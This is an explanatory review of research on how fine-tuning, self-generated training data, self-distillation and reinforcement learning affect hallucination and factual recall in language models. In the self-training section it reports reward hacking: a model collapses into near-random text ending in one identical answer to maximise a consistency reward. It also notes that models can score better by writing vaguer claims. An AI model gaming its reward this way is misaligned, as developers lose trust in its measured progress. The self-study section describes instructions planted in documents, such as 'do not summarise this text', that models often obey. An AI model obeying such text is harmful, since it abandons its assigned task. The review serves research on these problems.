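Accuracy on the known facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. Fine-tuning on known facts alone caused no such fall, so the new facts were responsible. Changing only the attention layers, which move information between words, protected the known facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This method is therefore useful for changing a model's style or format, but not for updating its knowledge.

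The model can lose more correct facts than it gains. It learned about 7,600 new facts, so if it lost 15% of the facts of this kind that it had known well, the loss would exceed the gain if there were more than about 50,000 of them. In the model of repeated rounds from the first section, this raises h0, the share of false claims that arise afresh, even though the training data contain no false claims to carry over.

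To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places in real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the places with blended names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while those with random identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points at any scale.

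If the model were running out of room, a million identifiers should have displaced old facts too. The habit of answering doesn't explain the difference well either, because both datasets reward the model for stating things it didn't previously know. Interference between similar names fits best. Mixing pieces of identifiers into the names produced intermediate cases, and the damage followed the similarity that the model's internal representations had shown before any fine-tuning:

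| Invented places (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple mathematical model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Suppose the model represents each place as a list of numbers, its key, and stores a fact by linking that key to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" strengthens the link from Bergadena's key to Greece. Milan's key is similar, so Greece also becomes a somewhat stronger answer for Milan:

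change in the score for Milan = learning rate × answer term × overlap between the two keys

The answer term depends on the country being scored and on how much probability the model already gave Greece. Over M new facts, many of these small changes in score cancel out, and their random spread grows roughly with √(M × average squared overlap). A hundred times as many facts therefore disturb an old answer about ten times as much. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when another country's score overtakes Italy's, which is less likely if Italy had a large lead. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that this predicts which facts are damaged more, not by how much. That caution is justified, because random identifiers caused little damage despite a similarity of 0.45 to real cities.

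Other work supports the idea that learning new facts affects unrelated answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Its own experiments suggest that a category made up entirely of new facts does more harm than a high share of new facts overall. They also suggest that the model pays less attention to the name in the question after training.

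The habit of answering may still cause other errors. Random identifiers look so different from names that a model could learn to guess only about identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues also tested facts that the model knew, whereas Kang and colleagues describe blind guessing on questions that a model can't answer. Interference could explain why a model gets Milan wrong, while guessing could explain why it invents a location for a village it has never seen mentioned.

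A better test would start with a model that already abstains when it doesn't know. Researchers could teach it facts about places with realistic names or random identifiers, then ask it about real cities and made-up villages. If the model learns a habit of answering, it should start giving locations for the made-up villages after either kind of training. If it lacks capacity, its errors about real cities should increase with the number of new facts, whatever the names look like. If the new facts interfere with old ones, the errors should mainly affect cities with similar names, and the wrong answers should often be countries from the new facts.

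Even then, a wrong answer wouldn't prove that the model had lost the old fact. Hu and colleagues found that models can misapply facts they know, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may damage recall without erasing the fact.

### From one document to a set of study questions

New facts usually come from documents, but training a model on an unmodified document teaches it surprisingly little. Developers therefore often have a model write study material about the document first.

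*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) did this with a small collection of articles and stories. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-4 turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens of new text. After training on it, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of four-choice questions about the sources without seeing them, up from 39.5%. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of points, while repeatedly rephrasing the sources worked less well. The scores cover only the new material, so they don't show how training affected the model's knowledge of older facts. Because a stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the training text, the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a model learns from its own output.

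SEAL is such a case. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage, lists some of its implications and trains on the list. The researchers then ask questions about the passage without showing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the list that leads to the best answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

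| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Self-written study material clearly helped here, and after two rounds of reinforcement learning it was slightly better than material written by GPT-4.1. But the reward depends only on the model's answers to the test questions, so it doesn't discourage false implications that leave those answers unchanged.

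Suppose a museum's web page announces that Ana Ruiz became its director in March 2026, replacing Tom Hale, who had led it since 2011. A developer wants a model to learn this from questions and answers that the model writes itself. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of process with two Qwen3 models and three sets of documents, and found that it can go wrong before training starts.

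The model first has to choose which questions to write. It may write twenty about Ruiz and none about Hale's years as director. In the experiments, between 6% and 25% of the source text never supported any question or answer, however many the model wrote, because it kept returning to the same passages. Adding a banner that called a paragraph the most important one raised the share of questions about it from 25.2% to 36.3%. Leftover web code had a larger effect. When the researchers inserted a piece of it, between 53% and 85% of the questions across six models were about that code, depending on the documents. Omissions can lead to false statements if the model learns to answer questions about museum directors without learning the date it needs.

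A question can also contain an invented fact, as "Why did Hale resign?" does when the page doesn't say that he resigned. The share of generated items without reliable support in the source ranged from 0.6% to 13.3%. For a set of clinical records, roughly 6,600 of the smaller model's 65,000 or so items were unsupported (10.2%). The larger model's share was 2.9%, but on a set of research papers it did slightly worse than the smaller one (1.0% against 0.6%). These figures depend on the judgement of Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the two models that wrote the questions.

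Next, the model reads the page again and writes the answers. If the page contains a line such as "do not summarise this text", the model may follow it instead of doing its task. Qwen3-1.7B followed this kind of instruction in 26% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 95%. A filter that removed suspicious sentences cut average compliance across all the instructions tested from 88% to 13%. These figures measure how often models follow instructions in the document, not how often they hallucinate, but a refusal or an off-topic answer still becomes training data.

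Finally, fine-tuning trains the model on the pairs. Even if every pair is correct, interference could make the model name Ana Ruiz as the director of other museums with similar names. If the data includes the invented resignation, the model may learn that too. Alimaskina and colleagues' figures describe the study material, not a model trained on it. They therefore show how many errors a model could learn, but not the carry-over rate, which depends on how many of those errors the trained model repeats.

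One safeguard is to choose in advance which sentence each question will be about, instead of letting the model choose. For the research papers, this reduced the share of questions about the inserted web code from 62% to 18%, but questions about single sentences can miss connections between them. A developer could also check every answer against the source before training, though this takes extra work.

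Forgetting is again a problem when a model learns several documents in turn. When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages and retested it after each one, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. They tested only facts the model had just learned, not facts from its original training. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the forgetting to a lack of checks on updates and proposes testing each update before accepting it.

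### Can the model act as its own teacher?

Two recent remedies are both called self-distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student.

To protect old facts, Kaplan and colleagues first fine-tune the model on known facts for one pass and freeze a copy. They then teach the model the new facts, with a penalty when its probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points, compared with 15 without the penalty, and the model learned almost as many new facts, with a difference of at most 1.5 points. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, which makes sense if the harm comes from shifts between competing answers rather than from how far the weights move.

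Self-distillation also helped with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers in which facts occur only incidentally. Normal fine-tuning on 15,000 of its examples reduced accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. The self-distilled model followed instructions at least as well as the normally fine-tuned one. Everyday instruction data therefore did much less damage than the 8,000 unknown facts did, at least in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

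*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model that is given the new information. For the museum, the teacher would have the announcement in its prompt, and the student would have only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Because the student is trained on its own wording, its style and other abilities should change less than if it were trained to copy answers from another source.

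Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its training data ended. These are the percentages of answers that met each standard:

| Method | All details correct | Some correct information and nothing false | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Training on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
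| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The middle column comes closest to measuring hallucination, because a single false statement makes an answer fail. After ordinary training on questions and answers, 5% of answers failed, compared with none after self-distillation. But an answer also fails if it contains nothing correct, so these aren't pure hallucination rates. With the right article in its prompt, the untrained model did at least as well in every column, although in practice a search may find the wrong article.

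These percentages also cover only the new facts. To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on skills such as answering chemistry questions and using software tools, then averaged their scores on six general benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average substantially, while self-distillation hardly changed it. One of the six benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether answers are true, but the others include tests of programming and following instructions. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether a model that has learned about an earthquake in Myanmar will start inventing details of older earthquakes.

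The method also produced a small hallucination. The student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text, because the teacher had used such phrases. Excluding the first few tokens of each answer from the training signal stopped this. A false detail in the middle of the teacher's answer would be harder to remove. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at each step, so if the teacher misreads the document, training pushes the student fully towards the mistake.

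Self-distillation works less well with smaller models because they make poor teachers. In a test on science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also needs about 2.5 times the computation and takes four times as long. The frozen copy in Kaplan and colleagues' method isn't given the new document, so it can't misread it, but it also can't correct a false training answer. Kaplan and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, and a developer could in principle combine them by using one copy of the model to explain the new document and another to preserve the old answers.

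## Can a model become more factual by training on its own answers?

The methods in the previous section teach a model new facts. A developer can instead train the model to guess less and more often state what it already knows. The training text can then come from the model itself, provided there is a way to separate its better answers from its worse ones.

### From ten biographies to a training signal

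Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set out an early version of the procedure. They applied it to Llama-1 and Llama-2, each with 7 billion weights:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of the same person, such as the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. It picks its words partly at random, so the biographies differ, and one may call him a flautist.
2. A second model, GPT-3.5, splits each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
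3. A verifier scores every claim, and the average becomes the biography's score.
4. The developer pairs up the biographies and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair.

Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs without any human labelling. For the last step, Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which minimises this quantity for each pair:

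loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer))

An answer's gain is the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of its probability. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the better biography becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

Tian and colleagues tried two verifiers. One was a small fact-checking model that compared each claim with Wikipedia. The other used no outside text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one, so if 18 were "the cello", the score was 0.9.

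Under this rule, a biography that calls Ma a flautist also gets 0.9 for that claim, because the score doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the most common answer. The rule rewards writing about topics on which the model answers consistently.

### Fewer false claims, or just fewer claims?

A model can raise its share of right claims by making fewer claims, so the table gives the average numbers of right and wrong claims per answer separately. The starting models had already been trained on all their own sampled answers, good and bad.

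| Model and task | Before | After, scored by Wikipedia | After, scored by the model's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong |
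| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong |

When Wikipedia was the verifier, training reduced the number of wrong claims in every case without reducing the number of right ones, so shorter answers can't explain the improvement. Results were mixed when the verifier was the model's own consistency. Llama-1's biographies shrank from about 26 claims to 13.5, of which 10.6 were right and 2.9 wrong. Deleting claims at random would have left about 7.2 right and 6.3 wrong, so the model dropped mostly false claims, though it lost some true ones too. On medical questions, the same model made slightly more false claims than before.

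The same type of automated fact-checker chose the training pairs and produced these counts, so the models could have learned to pass its checks without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues hired people to check answers from Llama-1 against Wikipedia. These checks confirmed the improvement. In the Wikipedia-scored version, the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical questions.

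Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that a model was less factual after training on more accurate answers written with outside help than after training on its own. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies with retrieved documents in its prompt, which made the text more accurate, and then trained the same model to write like that without the documents. They tested it on biographies of 183 people.

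| Version of Llama-2 7B | Share of claims right | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1% | 14.4 right, 22.0 wrong |
| The same, with retrieved documents in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 right, 15.9 wrong |
| Trained on its own biographies, unselected | 37.9% | 13.4 right, 21.8 wrong |
| Trained on the biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 right, 23.7 wrong |
| Trained to prefer its own better biographies to its worse ones | 41.6% | 15.4 right, 20.7 wrong |
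| Trained to prefer biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 right, 34.9 wrong |

The model trained on the most accurate text became the least accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to details in the documents that the model never learned, which push it to write such details whether or not it knows them. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar effect for short questions. Training the model on its own unselected text didn't help either. Only selecting among its own answers improved accuracy, by 2.5 points, far less than in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

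Lin and colleagues then applied the idea to the general training of a 70-billion-parameter chat model, using the model's own answers for factual requests and human answers for the rest. The resulting model averaged 28.5 wrong claims and 25.9 right ones per biography, compared with 35.0 and 24.6 after the usual training, and it followed instructions about as well. But before any chat training, the same model had averaged only 13.5 wrong claims and 15.3 right ones. Training for helpfulness had made the answers longer, and most of the extra claims were false even with the improved method.

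### Claims that the model "believes"

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), Newman and colleagues asked which claims a developer should keep in training data. They had three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Each model wrote ten texts per subject. The researchers split the texts into claims and discarded some, and another model combined the rest into a paragraph for training. If no claims remained, the training answer was a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [person]."

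One filter kept the claims that a Wikipedia article supported. The other kept the claims that passed a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations as it processes a claim to predict whether the claim is supported. Newman and colleagues describe these as claims the model believes. The table shows results for biographies by Mistral 7B.

| Training text | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Claims per answer | Refusals |
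|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Openings of Wikipedia articles | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| The same, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own filtered text worked better than training on Wikipedia, and filtering with the probe worked better than filtering by checking claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in the probe-filtered training set, compared with 100% by definition in the Wikipedia-filtered set. The probe's lead over the Wikipedia filter ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points across all models and tasks.

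These models wrote far less than the original. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims in a biography from the original Mistral, compared with about 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported in one from the best version, which also refuses nearly 30% of the time.

About half of the gain in precision comes from shorter answers. Training a model on claims kept at random made its answers almost as short as the other versions' and raised precision from 29.6% to 53.4%. Choosing claims with the probe added another 23 points. The random version may also have benefited from the filters. Newman and colleagues gave every version the same number of claims for a given text, based on the filter that kept the fewest. If a filter rejected everything about an obscure person, the random version presumably learned to refuse as well.

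Vagueness is harder to rule out, and it may explain some of the probe's lead over the Wikipedia filter. In Mistral's biographies, claims that only the probe accepted averaged 5.8 words, while claims that only the Wikipedia filter accepted averaged 7.0. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted "Raumer published books", and only the Wikipedia filter accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Each counts as one claim, so a model that learns to write the vaguer kind gets a better score while telling the reader less. Vagueness is less likely to explain the probe's much larger lead over random selection.

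Calling the accepted claims the model's beliefs also overstates its independence, because the researchers trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, labelled with the help of Wikipedia articles. The probe then works on people whose articles it never used, so a little outside checking evidently helps to filter claims that nobody checked. The benefit also carries over to other subjects. Mistral's biographies reached 68.6% after training only on filtered plot summaries, though the refusal rate rose to 44.5%. But the experiment doesn't show that a model can find its own errors without any outside source of truth.

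### What a verifier adds

Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted set is right. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after checking = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

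Here the odds that an answer is right rise from 1.5 to 4.5. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the odds don't change, however strict it is. Rejecting more wrong answers helps more than accepting more right ones. Halving the share of wrong answers accepted, from 30% to 15%, would make 90% of the set right, whereas accepting every right answer would only bring it to 83%.

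The same verifier is much less useful for obscure subjects. If 10% of the original answers are correct, 25% of the accepted answers are correct, so three quarters of the training examples are still false. A developer may do better on these subjects by replacing the answers with refusals, as Newman and colleagues did when no claim survived.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the errors were independent, a second pass would raise the share of right answers from 82% to 93%. But if the verifier accepts the same 12 wrong answers every time, repeating the check would remove none of them. The risk is greater when a model checks itself, because the same weights are used to produce a claim and to check it. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested, for instance, rarely corrected their errors about obscure facts when asked again.

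Outside verifiers make mistakes too. The fact-checking program that Newman and colleagues used agreed with human judgements on 83% of about 3,000 biographical claims. It also treats a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

Training can also reinforce false claims when a developer uses a good verifier to score only whole answers. In Tian and colleagues' method, a biography with four false claims can rank above one with eight. Training then makes the whole text more probable, including the four false claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by scoring individual sentences and training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds a yes-or-no factuality label to each answer to handle preference data in which the preferred answer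 is the less factual one.

### When a model votes on its own answers

A developer without a reference text can ask the model the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This works if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose instead that the right answer has a probability of 0.4, one wrong answer has 0.5, and others share the remaining 0.1. In a vote among 64 samples, the wrong answer comes first about four times in five. Training then rewards it and raises its probability, so it is more likely to win the next vote. Eventually the model always gives the wrong answer, and its accuracy on this question falls from 40% to zero. If the probabilities of the two leading answers were swapped, accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%.

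Training also removes a sign of the model's uncertainty. Before training, two answers to this question would differ more than half the time, so Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree, would often have prevented a false statement. After training, the model gives the same wrong answer both times, so the safeguard doesn't make it abstain.

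In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such votes as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained each model on a benchmark's questions without the correct answers, then tested it on the same benchmark. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The scores are percentages of right answers before and after training.

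| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and the trained models are even more accurate than the original models' majority votes. A model that learns a better method on one problem can use it on others, which improves later votes. On GPQA, which depends more on knowing scientific facts, scores changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points across the six models in the main experiment.

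Some of the gains may depend little on whether the votes are right. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards also raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math a lot, though not those of LLaMA or OLMo. This weakens the evidence from the Qwen rows more than the evidence from Llama 3.1.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried nearly the same method and trained for longer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 answers per question and tested it on problems outside the training set. With each of the three training sets, the model's best score was about twice its score before training. With two of them, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed,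 while the reward jumped.

By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the maximum reward, because identical answers always agree. A model that gave "1 January" for everyone's birthday would score just as well. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of questions with known answers, so this fix also depends on some information from outside the model.

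Later methods try to make the vote more reliable, although *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when the vote is reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything except the winner, so an answer that wins by 33 to 31 gets the same label as a unanimous one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore requires a clear majority before it rewards an answer, and adds negative labels to rule out answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses more than one view of the same data and does not take the reward solely from the model being trained.

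Requiring a larger majority would exclude the wrong answer with a probability of 0.5 but still accept one with a probability of 0.95. Only outside information helps in the second case. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before counting the votes, which can overturn a popular false answer. For a mathematics problem, the tool could be a program that redoes the calculation. For a birthday, it would have to be a search, and the result would be only as reliable as the page it found.

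### Surfacing an ability or adding to it

Even a perfect verifier can only choose among the answers a model writes. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested how far this limits self-training. In Strozzi's terms, self-training amplifies if it makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach with enough attempts. It compounds if each round helps more than the last, or if the model begins to solve problems the original couldn't solve even with many attempts.

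The experiment used Qwen3-4B and small text-editing tasks. The model saw two examples of a hidden rule, such as one that turns "Marie Curie" into "Curie, M.", and wrote a program to reproduce it. The verifier ran the program on further examples and compared the output letter by letter, so it took almost no compute and made practically no mistakes. After each round, the model trained on its own programs that had passed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of 8 or 64 attempts.

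| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Both tests indicate amplification. The trained model scores higher than the original with 8 attempts but lower with 64, because training moved probability towards solutions that the original found occasionally and away from others that it found very rarely. The original scored higher with 64 attempts in all four separate training runs. The gain also shrank from round to round. Averaged over those runs, the score with 8 attempts rose by 7.2 points and then 1.9 on the easier tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on the harder ones.

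On 79% of the easier tasks, the original model wrote at least one program that fit the two visible examples, but it wrote one that also worked on the hidden examples for only 68%. On the other 11% of tasks, every program that fit the visible examples failed on the hidden ones. These programs resemble hallucinations in that they pass the available check but are wrong, and selecting among them cannot yield a correct program.

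The study covers one small model, one artificial type of task and two rounds. Strozzi acknowledges earlier work in which long reinforcement learning, with measures to maintain exploration, enabled a model to solve problems it had never solved before that training. A verifier that rewards only correct programs does not encourage exploration, so the result may not apply to every kind of self-training.

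Alemohammad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a much looser procedure that uses no verifier. They had small models write text from nothing, then trained them on about 5 million tokens of that text. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved somewhat at reasoning, mathematics and programming, though some of the gains faded with further training. LLaMA-3.2-1B didn't improve at mathematics and got worse at programming. The researchers attribute the difference to what each model had learned in pretraining.

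Qwen2.5-0.5B also learned more from its own text than from that of the larger, more capable Qwen3-8B, which fits the findings of Lin and of Newman on biographies. But on TruthfulQA, the benchmark in the set closest to measuring truthfulness, training on the model's own text did no better than training on ordinary text from a public corpus. Self-generated text can apparently improve a model's reasoning without any particular benefit to its truthfulness.

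### From mathematics to facts

The limit that Strozzi describes probably applies to facts at least as strongly. If a model gives a person's correct birthday in one sample out of five, a good verifier can find it and training can make it the model's usual answer. If the date isn't in the weights, the model can't work it out. Still, 64 random guesses would include the right day about 16% of the time, and a verifier with access to the correct date would accept that guess. Training on it would teach the model a new fact, but the fact would have come from the verifier.

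The large gains from voting probably carry over much less well to factual recall. A model that improves its algebra on one problem can do better on others, but learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal anyone else's. For facts without a pattern, the model therefore can't become much more accurate than its original majority vote. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that this limit can be low, since the most likely answer was never right for 53% of their questions.

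Voting among a model's sampled answers is more useful for facts when the result can be "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Guesses at an arbitrary fact vary like this, so low agreement is a good reason to abstain. But voting can't catch a misconception that nearly every sample shares, which may happen when a model associates Einstein with relativity strongly enough to ignore the word "not". A developer could use agreement to choose which training questions should get "I don't know" as their answer. Measuring agreement once, on the original model, would be safest, because rewarding agreement destroys the variation that makes it informative.

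Outside fact-checking is possible but expensive. According to figures that Tian and colleagues cite, professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per model-written biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At that rate, checking the 2,960 biographies in their training set would cost nearly $12,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more answers. Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote 512 answers to mathematics problems per step. If those answers had been biographies, checking 400 steps of them would have cost roughly $800,000. Developers therefore use automated checkers, which make the errors described above. Even in mathematics, where final answers are cheap to check, doing so doesn't verify the reasoning that led to them.

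A model can help train a detector to check statements against a supplied document, which is easier than checking them against the world. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a detector on human labels to spot claims that a source doesn't support. It then trains a generator to write unsupported claims that the detector misses, and trains the detector on those claims. On two benchmarks, small detectors trained this way matched or outperformed more advanced models. The benchmarks measure only detection, so they don't show whether a model trained with the detector makes fewer false statements.

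## Does reinforcement learning teach a model the false claims in its own reasoning?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve it. The model makes several attempts at a question, called rollouts, and a verifier rewards those that end in the right answer. Training then makes the rewarded rollouts more likely. The verifier only has to compare the final answer with a known one, so it takes little compute and makes few mistakes. It also doesn't reward the model merely for agreeing with itself.

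A verifier that checks only the final answer can reward reasoning that contains false claims. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Mount Everest. The model's reasoning places Everest in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, then retracts both claims and reaches the right answer. The reward applies to the whole rollout, including the false claims.

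### One reward for every word

A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several rollouts for the same question. It gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one attempt is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven attempts are right, each right attempt gets only 0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

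Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the Everest rollout is the only right one in its group, training pushes up the probability of the Arizona claim seven times as strongly as it would if seven rollouts were right.

However, training doesn't always make a false claim more probable. If the claim appears only in a wrong rollout, training makes it less probable. If it appears in all eight rollouts, the advantages add up to zero and their effects on the claim roughly cancel out. Training therefore reinforces whatever accompanies right answers, which in a group of eight depends partly on chance.

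### Which false claims stick

Atmakuru and Goyal tested this on six open models with 4 to 30 billion weights, using two sets of questions. QuALITY asks about 265 books and articles. The models first trained on these texts, then answered questions about them without access to the text. TriviaQA asks about general knowledge, much of which the models had probably already learned. For each set, the researchers used about 3,600 questions for training, with eight rollouts per question, and held back another 1,000.

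For each training question, they picked a right rollout at random and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, find a false claim in its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one of four options, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?" with Arizona among the answers. The researchers put these questions to versions of the model saved during training and measured recall, the percentage of questions on which the model chose the false claim:

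memorization score = average recall after training on the rollout − recall just before

As a control, they did the same with false claims from the model's reasoning about the 1,000 held-out questions, which it never trained on. These are the averages for the six models:

| Source of the false claims | Recall before | Recall after | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, rewarded rollouts | 73.5 | 79.2 | 5.7 |
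| QuALITY, held-out questions | 79.8 | 80.2 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA, rewarded rollouts | 40.4 | 44.4 | 4.0 |
| TriviaQA, held-out questions | 42.1 | 42.0 | −0.1 |

Across both sets, recall of the rewarded false claims rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for the control. The score was positive for every model on both sets. Recall was already high before training on the rollout, which makes sense because the model had come up with the claims itself.

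False claims from wrong rollouts, by contrast, had an average score of −0.2 on QuALITY and −2.0 on TriviaQA, so training made some false claims more likely and others less likely. The models also improved on the held-out questions by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA after two passes through the training data. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning entrenches particular false claims, but it does not show that a model's statements become less accurate overall.

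In a separate test on TriviaQA, whether the model retracted a false claim made almost no difference to the claim's score. Retracted claims and other false claims differed by only 0.08 points on average. A manual check found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the "not retracted" labels were correct, so mislabelling would hide only about a fifth of any real difference. Retraction probably has little effect because training raises the probability of each word given the words before it, and the retraction comes after the claim. The model presumably also learns to write the retraction, but that helps only if it repeats the same reasoning.

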